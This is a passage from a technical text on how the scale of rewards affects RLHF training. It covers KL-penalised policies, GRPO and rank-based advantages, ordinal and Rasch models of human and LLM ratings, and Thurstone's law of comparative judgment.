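The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is smallest when the two are equal. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, the starting probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaled.

The table shows the optimum for three responses that are equally likely under the starting model.

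| Rewards | $\beta$ | Optimal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.94 |
| 11, 12, 13 | 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |

The rewards in the first two rows have the same order but produce different policies. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the best response is 2.7 times as likely as the second best, and with rewards of 1, 2 and 5 it is 20 times as likely. In general, the ratio between two responses' probabilities changes by a factor of $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, so the difference between their rewards determines how far the policy moves. Shifting a little probability from one response to another gains reward in proportion to that difference. At the optimum, any further small shift would raise the penalty by as much as it raises the reward.

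### Changes that leave the policy the same

The third row of the table adds 10 to every reward. This multiplies the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z$ by the same factor, so the factor cancels and the policy stays the same. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because it adds the same amount to the objective for every policy. Rescaling the rewards, as in the last two rows, changes the policy unless the developer multiplies $\beta$ by the same factor.

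These are the changes that Stevens permits for an interval scale, plus a separate zero point for each prompt. The unit must be the same for all prompts because there is only one $\beta$. If a developer multiplied the rewards for one prompt by 10, the penalty would restrain the policy much less on that prompt. The prompt would also have more influence during training on the weights that all prompts share.

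*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out such invariances for agents that take many steps in an environment. For one standard type of policy, which trades reward against randomness at a fixed rate, two reward functions produce the same behaviour only if they differ in one or both of two ways. The first is *potential shaping*, which adds and subtracts amounts that depend on the agent's situation. For a single response to a prompt, this reduces to adding a constant for each prompt. The second redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward, which makes no difference when each response has only one outcome.

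The size of rewards matters when outcomes are random, even without a penalty. Suppose an assistant can make a safe edit to a program, which always leads to a result with reward 2, or a risky edit, which is equally likely to lead to a worse result or a better one. If those two results have rewards of 1 and 3, both edits have an expected reward of 2. If the better result instead has a reward of 5, the risky edit has an expected reward of 3, and the policy should choose it. The three results rank the same in both cases, so their ranking can't determine which edit is better. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that error-free comparisons, which reveal only an order, are insufficient when outcomes are random.

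A rater's choices between gambles would reveal the distances between ratings. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, some utility function represents them by its expected value. The choices determine everything about this function except its zero point and unit, so it is an interval scale. For example, a rater who preferred a guaranteed result rated 2 to an even chance of the worst or the best result would reveal that the 2 is closer in utility to the best than to the worst. Standard rating and comparison tasks don't ask raters to choose between gambles. Lambert also doubts that the theorem's conditions hold for RLHF, because people's preferences drift and may be inconsistent.

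Maximising expected reward under a penalty treats rewards as interval data, whether they come from averaged ratings, model judges or comparisons. Fitting the reward model to comparisons avoids using the numbers assigned to rating categories, but the policy still depends on the distances between the fitted rewards.

### Experiments that keep the order and change the sizes

Razin and colleagues tested the effect of these distances by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human preferences. One training reward ranked all responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. The others came from reward models that the team had trained on comparisons, and these models made mistakes. The team put all the rewards on a common scale so that the results don't just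 reflect a change of unit.

The reward with the perfect ranking raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. Its variance over the starting model's responses was 0.11, compared with 0.63 for one of the faster rewards, which ranked only 66% of pairs of these responses correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training, because the objective is nearly flat when the likely responses have similar rewards. The inaccurate rewards lose their advantage with longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner under them and can fall as the policy exploits errors in the reward model.

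Some changes to the distances are deliberate. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from Bradley–Terry rewards and train the policy on

$$
u(x,y)=\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr)
$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of a response to prompt $x$ that is already good enough. The transformation keeps the order but flattens differences above the reference. Suppose raters would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With the original rewards and a $\beta$ of 1, training makes the second response about 10 times as likely relative to the first as it was before. With the transformed rewards, the factor is only 1.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues argue that people would see little difference between two such responses and that a reward model probably can't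 tell them apart reliably.

Policies were trained for helpfulness and for harmlessness, with both transformed and untransformed rewards. At every distance from the starting model, the policies trained on transformed rewards beat the starting model more often than those trained on untransformed rewards, according to two model judges. They also relied less on habits that the reward model scored too highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

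Tests of each part of the transformation alone agree with the algebra. Subtracting the reference reward changed nothing, since it is a constant for each prompt. Applying the curve without the reference gave worse results than the original rewards. A Bradley–Terry model does not determine what constant is added to all the rewards for a prompt, but that constant changes the effect of the curve. Without a reference, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 lead to probabilities of 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37 in the three-response example, whereas rewards of 11, 12 and 13 leave all three at about a third.

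The transformation can affect even best-of-n when the reward is a sum. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. Their original rewards have the same sum, but the transformed sum is higher for the first, more balanced response. In experiments with up to 191 samples per prompt, selecting by the transformed sum produced more responses above the starting model's median on both qualities.

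### Normalising rewards within a group

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, rescales rewards before using them. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of $G$ responses, and the optimiser computes an *advantage* for each:

$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
$$

A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels only changes that multiply all the rewards by a positive number or add a constant to them. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and rewards of 10, 20 and 30 therefore both give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A nonlinear recoding changes the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, and normalisation does not undo this. For example, rewards of 1, 2 and 5 give advantages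 of −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, so training now makes the middle response less likely.

Groups of two are an exception. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the better response then always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so only the order counts. They also show that, in the policy GRPO settles on, a response's probability increases with its expected advantage but doesn't follow the exponential formula, partly because GRPO's usual penalty behaves like a KL divergence in the opposite direction.

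Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size, and *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, describes it as an implicit weight of one over the standard deviation. If half of a group's responses have a reward of 3.9 and the other half 4.1, their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as with rewards of 1 and 5. The division removes arbitrary differences in reward scale between prompts, but also real differences in how much better some responses are than others.

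Normalising a sum of rewards leaves their relative scales unchanged. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling the individual rewards can change which responses GRPO favours. Weights like those NVIDIA's team gave to helpfulness and correctness would therefore still matter under GRPO.

### Training on ranks

Reinforcement learning can also use the order alone. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, adapted standard algorithms to ordinal rewards and got results comparable to those of the numerical versions on several simple control problems. For language models, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ranks:

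$$
A_i=2-\frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}
$$

where $\rho_i$ is 1 for the response with the highest reward and $G$ for the one with the lowest. Any three rewards in the same order then give advantages of −2, 0 and 2.

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO at the same training steps. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, GPT-5 as judge chose GOPO's responses over GRPO's in 52 to 61% of cases on summarisation and 46 to 59% on chat. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Some of this speed may come from larger updates rather than from ignoring the sizes of the rewards, because GOPO's advantages have 1.7 times the variance of GRPO's with eight responses per prompt, and both methods used the same learning rate. Choi and colleagues link the larger updates to faster drift from the starting model.

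Another approach replaces each reward with the response's chance of beating a random response from the starting model, counting ties as half. In *InfAlign* (2024), Balashankar, Sun and colleagues call this the calibrated reward. Maximising it under the KL penalty gives the best trade-off between the policy's win rate against the starting model and its drift from that model. In the three-response example, the calibrated rewards are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 whether the original rewards were 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 5. With a $\beta$ of 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45. The spacing depends instead on how often the starting model gives each response. If it gave the best response 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the calibrated rewards would be 0.05, 0.15 and 0.60, with a much larger gap between the top two.

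The right spacing also depends on how people will use the model. If users will see only the best of n samples, Balashankar and colleagues show that the developer should transform the calibrated reward again before training. In their experiments, this raised win rates by up to 3 to 8% when the model was used as intended.

Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, apply a similar idea to ratings from 1 to 10 by a model judge. They split each rating into yes-no questions, such as whether it is at least 6, normalise the answers to each question within the group, and add up the results. Their main concern was noise in the ratings, because a judge that rated the same eight responses 16 times often ranked them differently. With the better of two weighting schemes, the average score on three benchmarks was 0.481, compared with 0.469 for GRPO. The number of categories between two responses still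 affects the size of the update, because a rating of 5 passes three more thresholds than a rating of 2, even though the method doesn't use the category numbers as distances.

All three methods replace the distances between rewards with their own spacing, based on equally spaced ranks, the starting model's typical responses or the number of thresholds. This protects the policy from arbitrary distances but can also discard ones that matter. With GOPO, for example, the worst response in a group has an advantage of −2 whether it is slightly clumsy or dangerous.

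## Modelling ratings instead of averaging them

Averaging takes the distances between ratings from the category numbers, and training on ranks discards them. Developers can also estimate these distances by fitting a statistical model of how raters choose categories to many ratings. The fitted model shows where the boundaries between categories lie and how strict each rater is. The two main kinds are ordered probit models and Rasch models. Ordered probit models show how averages can put two responses in the wrong order, and Rasch models provide the best argument for adding ratings up.

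### Thresholds on a latent scale

The *ordered probit model* assumes that each response has a *latent quality*, an unobserved position on a continuous scale. A rater perceives this quality with some random variation and reports the category that contains the perceived value. *Thresholds* mark the boundaries between categories. If the perceived values of a response follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the probability of category $k$ is

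$$
P(k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1}-\mu}{s}\right)
$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, and $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{K-1}$ are the thresholds between the $K$ categories. The lowest category has no lower boundary and the highest has no upper one, so $\tau_0=-\infty$ and $\tau_K=\infty$. The spread $s$ covers both careless errors and real differences in what raters value.

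Suppose the thresholds between five categories are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Response D has a latent mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5, so nearly everyone considers it good. Response E has a higher latent mean of 1.8 but a spread of 2, so opinions about it vary widely.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of D's ratings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 4.48 |
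| Share of E's ratings | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 4.13 |

E is better on the latent scale, but D has the higher mean rating. The cause is the limited range of the rating scale, not unequal steps, since the thresholds are evenly spaced. A rater who perceives E at 4 on the latent scale, far above the last threshold, can give it only a 5, the same as a rater who perceives it at 1.6. But raters who find E poor can score it up to four categories lower, which pulls down its mean. To put E ahead by recoding, a developer would have to make the step from 4 to 5 almost seven times as wide as each of the others.

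Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, call this error an *inversion* and describe two others. In a *false alarm*, responses with the same latent mean have different average ratings. In a *miss*, responses with different latent means have the same average. All three can occur with the thresholds above:

| Error | First response | Second response | Mean ratings |
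|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | mean 1.5, spread 0.5 | mean 1.5, spread 2 | 4.48 and 3.97 |
| Miss | mean 1.5, spread 0.5 | mean 2.6, spread 2 | 4.48 and 4.48 |
| Inversion | mean 1.5, spread 0.5 | mean 1.8, spread 2 | 4.48 and 4.13 |

Liddell and Kruschke also searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales. All 68 articles that analysed ordinal data treated the category numbers as measurements with equal steps. Liddell and Kruschke show that averaging over several rating questions leads to the same errors as averaging a single one. Adding correctness and coherence to helpfulness, as NVIDIA's team did, therefore doesn't remove those errors.

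Analysts can't reliably detect these errors from the averages themselves. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial for psychologists, conclude that an analyst often has to fit an ordinal model to find out whether averages are good enough, and can then simply use that model's results.

None of this shows how often averages mislead in practice. In *Ordinal Models*, an online tutorial, one film is ahead of another by 0.14 standard deviations when the ratings are treated as numbers, but behind by 0.20 on the latent scale. The tutorial describes the example as cherry-picked and the general rate of such disagreements as unknown.

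*Which movie is rated better* (2017), a blog post, fits a single ordered probit model to the ratings of 30 films. Each film has its own latent mean and spread, but all films share the same thresholds because viewers see the same scale. The model needs this assumption because, with five categories, one film's ratings provide only four independent proportions, too few to determine four thresholds as well as a mean and a spread. Some pairs of films have nearly equal averages but very different latent means, and in at least one pair the film with the higher average has the lower latent mean. A reader objected that the model still assumes that all viewers use the thresholds in the same way.

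The ranking of latent means also depends on an assumption about the latent scale. Suppose an analyst replaces every latent value $q$ with $-e^{-q}$ and transforms the thresholds in the same way. This keeps the order of the values but stretches the lower end of the scale. Every category keeps its probability, so the new model fits the ratings equally well. On the new scale, D has a mean of −0.25 and E a mean of −1.22, so D is ahead again. Bond and Lang raised this objection against happiness surveys. The ordered probit model avoids assuming equal steps between categories, but it still assumes that normally distributed values are the right ones to average.

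The assumption affects the order only because D and E have different spreads. If two responses have the same spread, the one with the higher latent mean dominates the other, so no order-preserving change of either scale can reverse them. Averages are therefore unreliable mainly when raters disagree more about one response than about another. Estimating a separate spread for each response requires many ratings per response, and reward datasets often have only three to five.

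Ordinal models have another advantage for comparisons between whole systems. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data*, tested how often an ordinal model and a linear model, which treats ratings as numbers, detect a real difference between two text-generation systems. They fitted ordered probit models to six datasets of human ratings of texts such as summaries, chat replies and restaurant descriptions. They used the estimates to simulate experiments with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 raters per text. The true difference ranged from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds to the full distance. They ran 100 simulated experiments for each combination and analysed the data with both models.

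The ordinal model was always more likely to detect the difference, especially when ratings varied a lot or the difference was small. With 50 texts it did about as well as the linear model with 100. In the real datasets, 9 of 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than three-quarters of the distance between thresholds. With 100 texts and three ratings per text, researchers would need the ordinal model to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time, unless the ratings varied unusually little. Howcroft and Rieser simulated the ratings with ordered probit models, so the test favours an analysis that makes the same assumptions. The results show how much less likely a linear analysis is to detect a difference if those assumptions are correct.

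### The Rasch models

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed his models for tests of intelligence and attainment. For a yes-no item, the probability that a person answers correctly is

$$
P(\text{yes})=\sigma(\theta-\delta)
$$

where $\theta$ is the person's ability, $\delta$ is the item's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. (This $\theta$ has nothing to do with the weights of a reward model, for which machine-learning papers use the same letter.) Applied to a language model's responses, $\theta$ is the latent quality of a response, and $\delta$ is the difficulty of a criterion such as "explains every technical term". A response whose quality equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of a yes, and one that is a unit better has a 73% chance. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve with a second response in place of the criterion.

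The logarithm of the odds of a yes is $\theta-\delta$. For two responses on the same criterion, the difference between these log-odds is $(\theta_1-\delta)-(\theta_2-\delta)=\theta_1-\theta_2$. The $\delta$ cancels, so an easy criterion and a hard one give the same comparison between the responses. Rasch's followers call this property *invariance* and consider it essential to measurement.

David Andrich's rating-scale model of 1978 extends the idea to ordered categories:

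$$
\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\tau_k,\qquad k=2,\dots,K
$$

$P_k$ is the probability of category $k$, and the threshold $\tau_k$ is now the value of $\theta-\delta$ at which categories $k-1$ and $k$ are equally likely. Thresholds in the ordered probit model must be in ascending order because each one separates all the categories below it from all those above, but Rasch thresholds can be in any order. If a three-category scale has $\tau_2=1$ and $\tau_3=-1$, a response with $\theta=\delta$ gets the lowest and highest categories 42% of the time each and the middle category only 16% of the time. The middle category is not the most likely one at any level of quality. Andrich considers such *disordered thresholds* evidence that the categories don't work as successive levels, which removes the justification for numbering them 1, 2 and 3.

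The difference between the two kinds of threshold also affects what happens when an analyst merges categories. In an exchange published as *Rasch sensitivity and Thurstone insensitivity to graded responses* (1994), Andrich and the psychometrician Ben Wright discuss the consequences. In an ordered probit model, merging categories 4 and 5 removes one threshold and leaves everything else unchanged. In a Rasch model, the log-odds of the merged category against category 3 become

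$$
\theta-\delta-\tau_4+\log\bigl(1+e^{\theta-\delta-\tau_5}\bigr)
$$

The last term changes with $\theta$, so the merged data no longer follow a Rasch model. Andrich considers this sensitivity an advantage because it helps an analyst find out how many categories raters really distinguish. An ordered probit model fits merged categories as well as separate ones, whether or not raters use the categories as intended.

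Bürkner and Vuorre are less impressed by this class of models because they struggle to think of a natural process by which people would choose between neighbouring categories in this way. They say the reason for using it is mathematical convenience. Ratings often don't show which class of model is better. *Ordinal Models* fits both classes to 1,160 festivalgoers' ratings of their mood in six categories, and their predictive scores differ by only 0.7, with a standard error of 0.6.

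*Many-facet* Rasch models, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, add the rater. If rater $j$ judges response $n$ on criterion $i$, then

$$
\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta_n-\alpha_j-\delta_i-\tau_k
$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the rater's *severity*. A rater with a severity of 1 rates every response as if its quality were one unit lower. Like difficulty, severity cancels when we compare two responses, provided the same raters judge both.

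When a model fits the data poorly, statisticians usually change the model. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that analysts in the Rasch tradition instead require the data to fit the model, and treat a misfit as information about the criteria, the raters or the idea of quality behind them. They might rewrite a confusing criterion, merge categories or exclude an erratic rater, because difficulty and severity cancel out only in data that fit. But a rater may also misfit because they have different values, and excluding them makes the scale more consistent by narrowing what it measures.

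### When the total score is enough

Suppose that the many-facet model holds and that the same raters judge every response on the same criteria. Let $m_{ij}$ be the category number from rater $j$ on criterion $i$, and let $T$ be the sum of these numbers for one response. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual ratings gives

$$
P(\text{all ratings}\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta T}}{Z(\theta)}\,h(\text{ratings}),\qquad T=\sum_{i,j}m_{ij}
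$$

The factor $h$ contains the difficulties, severities and thresholds but not $\theta$. The factor $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every response. The ratings therefore affect the estimate of $\theta$ only through their total, $T$. This makes $T$ a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that the individual ratings add no information about $\theta$ beyond what $T$ provides. For example, ratings of 2, 5 and 5 lead to the same estimate as three ratings of 4.

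This result doesn't require evenly spaced thresholds. Response B from the earlier example, with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5, has a total of 16, and response A, with five ratings of 3, has a total of 15. Under the model, B's estimated quality is higher wherever the thresholds lie. The total counts every step equally because the model assumes that the log-odds between any two neighbouring categories rise equally fast with quality. The recoding 1, 2, 4, 4.5, 5 would be right if, compared with the log-odds between categories 1 and 2, those between 2 and 3 rose twice as fast and those for the two highest steps rose half as fast. The strength of this defence is that it replaces a convention about numbers with a claim that a developer can test with enough ratings.

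However, the model also assumes that raters disagree about a response only because of chance and differences in their severity. B's ratings make this implausible. With five equally severe raters and thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the best estimate of B's quality is 0.22. A response of that quality should get a 3 or a 4 about 69% of the time, so the probability that none of the five raters gives it either score is about 0.3%. Rasch models have no separate spread for each response, so they can't represent the differences in spread that produced the inversion between D and E. For a response that divides raters, the total may be a poor summary even though it is a sufficient statistic under the model.

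Where the model does hold, the total gives the order of the responses but not the distances between them. With the same thresholds, and with difficulty and severity set to 0, mean ratings correspond to the following values:

| Mean rating | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated $\theta$ | 0 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 3.78 | no finite value |

A rise in the average rating from 3.0 to 3.4 adds 0.44 to $\theta$, while a rise from 4.5 to 4.9 adds 1.73, about four times as much. Near the top of the scale, further improvement barely changes the average because most ratings are already 5. If every rating is 5, the ratings set no upper limit on quality.

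For best-of-n sampling, a developer can use either the mean rating or $\theta$, since both rank responses in the same order. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the two rewards lead to different policies, because training on $\theta$ gives much more weight to differences between excellent responses than training on the mean does. Sufficiency therefore justifies using the total to summarize the ratings, but not using it as the reward.

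### Different raters for different responses

Few reward datasets have the same raters for every response, since a project with 10,000 prompts needs many people. When the raters differ, $Z(\theta)$ differs between responses, so the same total can indicate different levels of quality.

Suppose two responses both have a quality of 0. With the thresholds above, raters with a severity of −1 give the first an average of 3.87, while raters with a severity of 1 give the second an average of 2.13. If the second response were better, with a quality of 0.5, the strict raters would still give it an average of only 2.54, more than a full category below the first.

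The effect of differences in rater severity depends on how raters are assigned to responses. In HelpSteer2, a rater judged both responses to a prompt, so a strict panel lowers both ratings by roughly the same amount, which has little effect on the optimal policy. If the developer assigns raters at random, differences in severity act mostly as noise, which a reward model can average out over thousands of responses. They do the most harm when severity is linked to the kind of response. For example, if a stricter group of raters judges the outputs of a newer model, the reward model may learn to penalise that model's style.

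A common remedy is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. This removes constant differences in severity and corrects for raters who use more or less of the scale, as long as all raters see equally good responses on average. Suppose one rater gives three responses a 4, a 5 and a 5, while another gives three different responses a 1, a 2 and a 2. Both sets become −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. This is the right correction if the second rater was just stricter, but it erases a real difference in quality if the second rater's responses were worse.

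Distinguishing these two explanations requires annotators to rate some of the same items. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, built this overlap into their data collection. Each of their 11,143 annotators labelled 26 social media comments, including 6 from a shared reference set. The other comments also overlapped between annotators. Someone who gives the reference comments lower labels than others do is probably strict, and a many-facet model can apply this estimate of strictness to the annotator's other 20 comments.

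Standardising has other limits that overlap doesn't remove. Like the normalisation in GRPO, it leaves the relative distances between a rater's categories unchanged, and it can't separate two responses that both received a 5. Neither standardising nor a many-facet model with a single severity for each rater can correct for a rater who is strict about some kinds of response and lenient about others.

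### Language models as raters

Researchers in 2026 used Rasch models mainly to examine language models that act as raters. Their evaluation studies tested the assumptions behind averaging a model's ratings, but none trained a policy on the corrected scores.

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate comments from Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech dataset. The questionnaire has ten items, ranging from the sentiment of a comment to whether it calls for genocide. Nine items have five ordered answers and one has three. The team fitted a many-facet model to the language models' ratings of up to 5,990 comments and checked each item's thresholds.

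The thresholds for sentiment, respect, humiliation, and attacking or defending a group were in the right order. Insults and a group's status each had one pair of thresholds out of order, and the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide showed no general order. Yet the models agreed closely on most items. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.758 on violence. Raters can agree closely despite disordered thresholds if, for instance, they all give the two extreme answers to the same comments and almost never use the middle ones. The middle numbers then don't represent intermediate amounts of what the item is meant to measure, even if the ratings are reliable.

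People had similar trouble with these items. To get a well-functioning scale from the human ratings, Sachdeva and Boudol used a version of the data in which eight of the ten items had fewer categories, and five of these had only two. Averaging ratings from a five-point rubric is therefore risky if developers haven't checked whether raters can distinguish five levels.

The comments' overall scores were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.916 between the language models' scale and the human scale. Faults in individual items may thus have little effect on the ranking of comments when a model combines ten items, but a reward based on one item has no other items to offset its faults. The most extreme items were also much further apart on the language models' scale than on the human scale.

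All nine language models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning here that they were quicker to call a comment hateful. Their severity was often not invariant. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly stricter, and the odds of moving up one category changed by a factor of up to 1.84. Severity also varied with the group that a comment targeted, and 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group differed significantly from what a single severity per model would predict. Subtracting one number for each judge would leave these differences in the scores.

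Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied ratings of 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. They fitted one many-facet model to the ratings of eight people and another to those of 17 small language models. The language models' ratings separated good from bad summaries more reliably than the human ratings did (reliability of 0.948 versus 0.859), but the two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.372. A well-fitting Rasch scale can therefore measure something consistently without measuring what people mean by quality.

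Cong and colleagues also computed, for each summary and dimension, how far the actual ratings were from those the fitted model predicted. These deviations had a correlation of only 0.145 between people and language models, so the two groups were inconsistent about different cases. The language models' ratings deviated most on consistency with the source, and the human ratings on coherence. When the team used only the three expert raters and the seven largest language models, the rank correlation between the two groups' quality estimates rose to 0.688, but the one between their deviations was just 0.092. Correcting for severity doesn't remove such errors or show which cases need a human rater.

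Essay scoring provides the clearest test of what rescaling can achieve. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below. All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant shift doesn't change a correlation. On four sets of English essays, the language models differed in severity by 15 to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% for two trained human raters.

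Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to adjust each model's scores and measured the typical error on other essays. Subtracting each model's average deviation reduced the error from 191 points to 160, and a linear rescaling, which also corrects the spread of the scores, reduced it to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, with an error of 178, because it overfit the 100 essays. About four-fifths of the original error remained after the best adjustment. Some of this may come from the human scores, since the dataset doesn't document who gave them, but much of the rest reflects disagreement about individual essays.

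Severity also varied with quality. The language models were stricter with good essays than with weak ones on two of the four English sets, showed no such pattern on the third, and were stricter with weak essays on the fourth. Where strictness increases with quality, subtracting a constant doesn't fully correct the scores, because they understate the difference between good and weak texts. A reward with this fault would give the policy too little incentive to improve responses that are already good.

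Replacing a judge with a newer version also changes the scale. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score for the same essays by 133 points. A uniform shift would cancel out in methods that compare responses to the same prompt, but it would affect any fixed cut-off and any comparison of scores from before and after the update.

### From a measurement model to a reward

A developer could also use these models to train the reward. The simplest way is to keep the reward network and replace the squared error with the probability of the observed category. If rater $j$ gives a response category $m$, the loss for this rating is

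$$
L_{\text{ordinal}}=-\log\Bigl[\Phi\bigl(\tau_m+\alpha_j-r(x,y)\bigr)-\Phi\bigl(\tau_{m-1}+\alpha_j-r(x,y)\bigr)\Bigr]
$$

Training estimates the thresholds and severities together with the network that computes $r(x,y)$. With squared error, a reward of 6 for a response rated 5 is penalised as much as a reward of 4. With the ordinal loss, a higher reward always makes the highest category more likely, so the network isn't penalised for placing an outstanding response far above the last threshold. Because the network learns from all responses together, a few ratings per response can be enough. But this version fixes the spread at 1 for every response, so it doesn't solve the problem of responses that divide raters. The same loss works for graded comparisons if the difference between two rewards replaces $r(x,y)$.

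Kennedy and colleagues built something close to such a reward model, but used it to measure hate speech rather than to train a policy. They removed annotators whose labels appeared to be of poor quality, then used a many-facet Rasch model to combine ten ordinal labels for each of 50,070 comments into a single score. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model, to predict this score from the text. The best version received the annotator's estimated severity as an additional input, predicted the ten labels and converted them into a Rasch score.

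These predictions had a correlation of 0.843 with the Rasch scores, only slightly higher than the 0.839 for a simpler network that predicted the scores directly. Treating the labels as ordered categories was no better than treating them as unordered ones. The main effect of the Rasch model was to remove differences in annotators' severity from the scores that even the simpler network learned to predict. Sunkavalli also cites Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), who apply many-facet models to human labels used in AI systems.

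Developers who used this approach for rewards would need some responses that many raters judge and enough ratings to check the thresholds. They would also have to decide how to handle raters who don't fit the model and whether the policy should maximise $\theta$. A unit of $\theta$ describes how much more likely raters are to choose a higher category, which need not match how much more useful the response is.

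## How paired comparisons yield a scale

A comparison contains no category numbers, so the classical models infer the distances on a scale from how inconsistently raters choose. Raters prefer the worse of two responses fairly often when the other is only slightly better, but rarely when it is much better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone expressed this relationship as a formula in 1927, and developers train most reward models with a closely related loss.

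### Thurstone's law

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* deals with things such as handwriting samples, which people can compare for excellence but can't measure with an instrument. A person who compares the same two samples repeatedly doesn't always choose the same one. Thurstone concluded that the impression a sample makes varies from one viewing to the next, around a typical value on a latent scale.

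Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average impressions of two responses, which serve as their scale values. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standard deviations of the impressions, or their spreads. In any one comparison, the rater chooses response 1 if its impression is the larger, so that the difference between the two impressions is positive. If the impressions follow normal distributions, their difference does too. Its mean is $\mu_1-\mu_2$, and the probability that response 1 wins is the share of its distribution above zero:

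$$
P(1\text{ beats }2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1s_2}}\right)
$$

$\Phi$ is the normal curve from the ordered probit model, and the square root is the standard deviation of the difference. The correlation $\rho$ is positive if a rater who gets an unusually good impression of one response tends to get an unusually good impression of the other.

Researchers know the win rate and want the distance, so they solve for it. Let $x_{12}$ be the point that has a share of the standard normal distribution below it equal to response 1's win rate. It is 0 for a win rate of 50%, 0.67 for 75% and 1.28 for 90%. Then

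$$
\mu_1-\mu_2=x_{12}\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1s_2}
$$

The law of comparative judgment expresses the distance between two responses in units of the noise in raters' judgments. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone points out that the law requires only the proportion of judgments that go each way, not a physical measurement or a correct answer.

Comparing every pair of $n$ items gives $n(n-1)/2$ equations, but each equation adds another unknown correlation, so the law is unsolvable in this general form. Thurstone therefore described five cases that make progressively more assumptions.

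| Case | Assumptions | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| I | One rater judges each pair many times, and the correlation is the same for every pair | $2n-1$ |
| II | As in Case I, but many raters judge each pair once | $2n-1$ |
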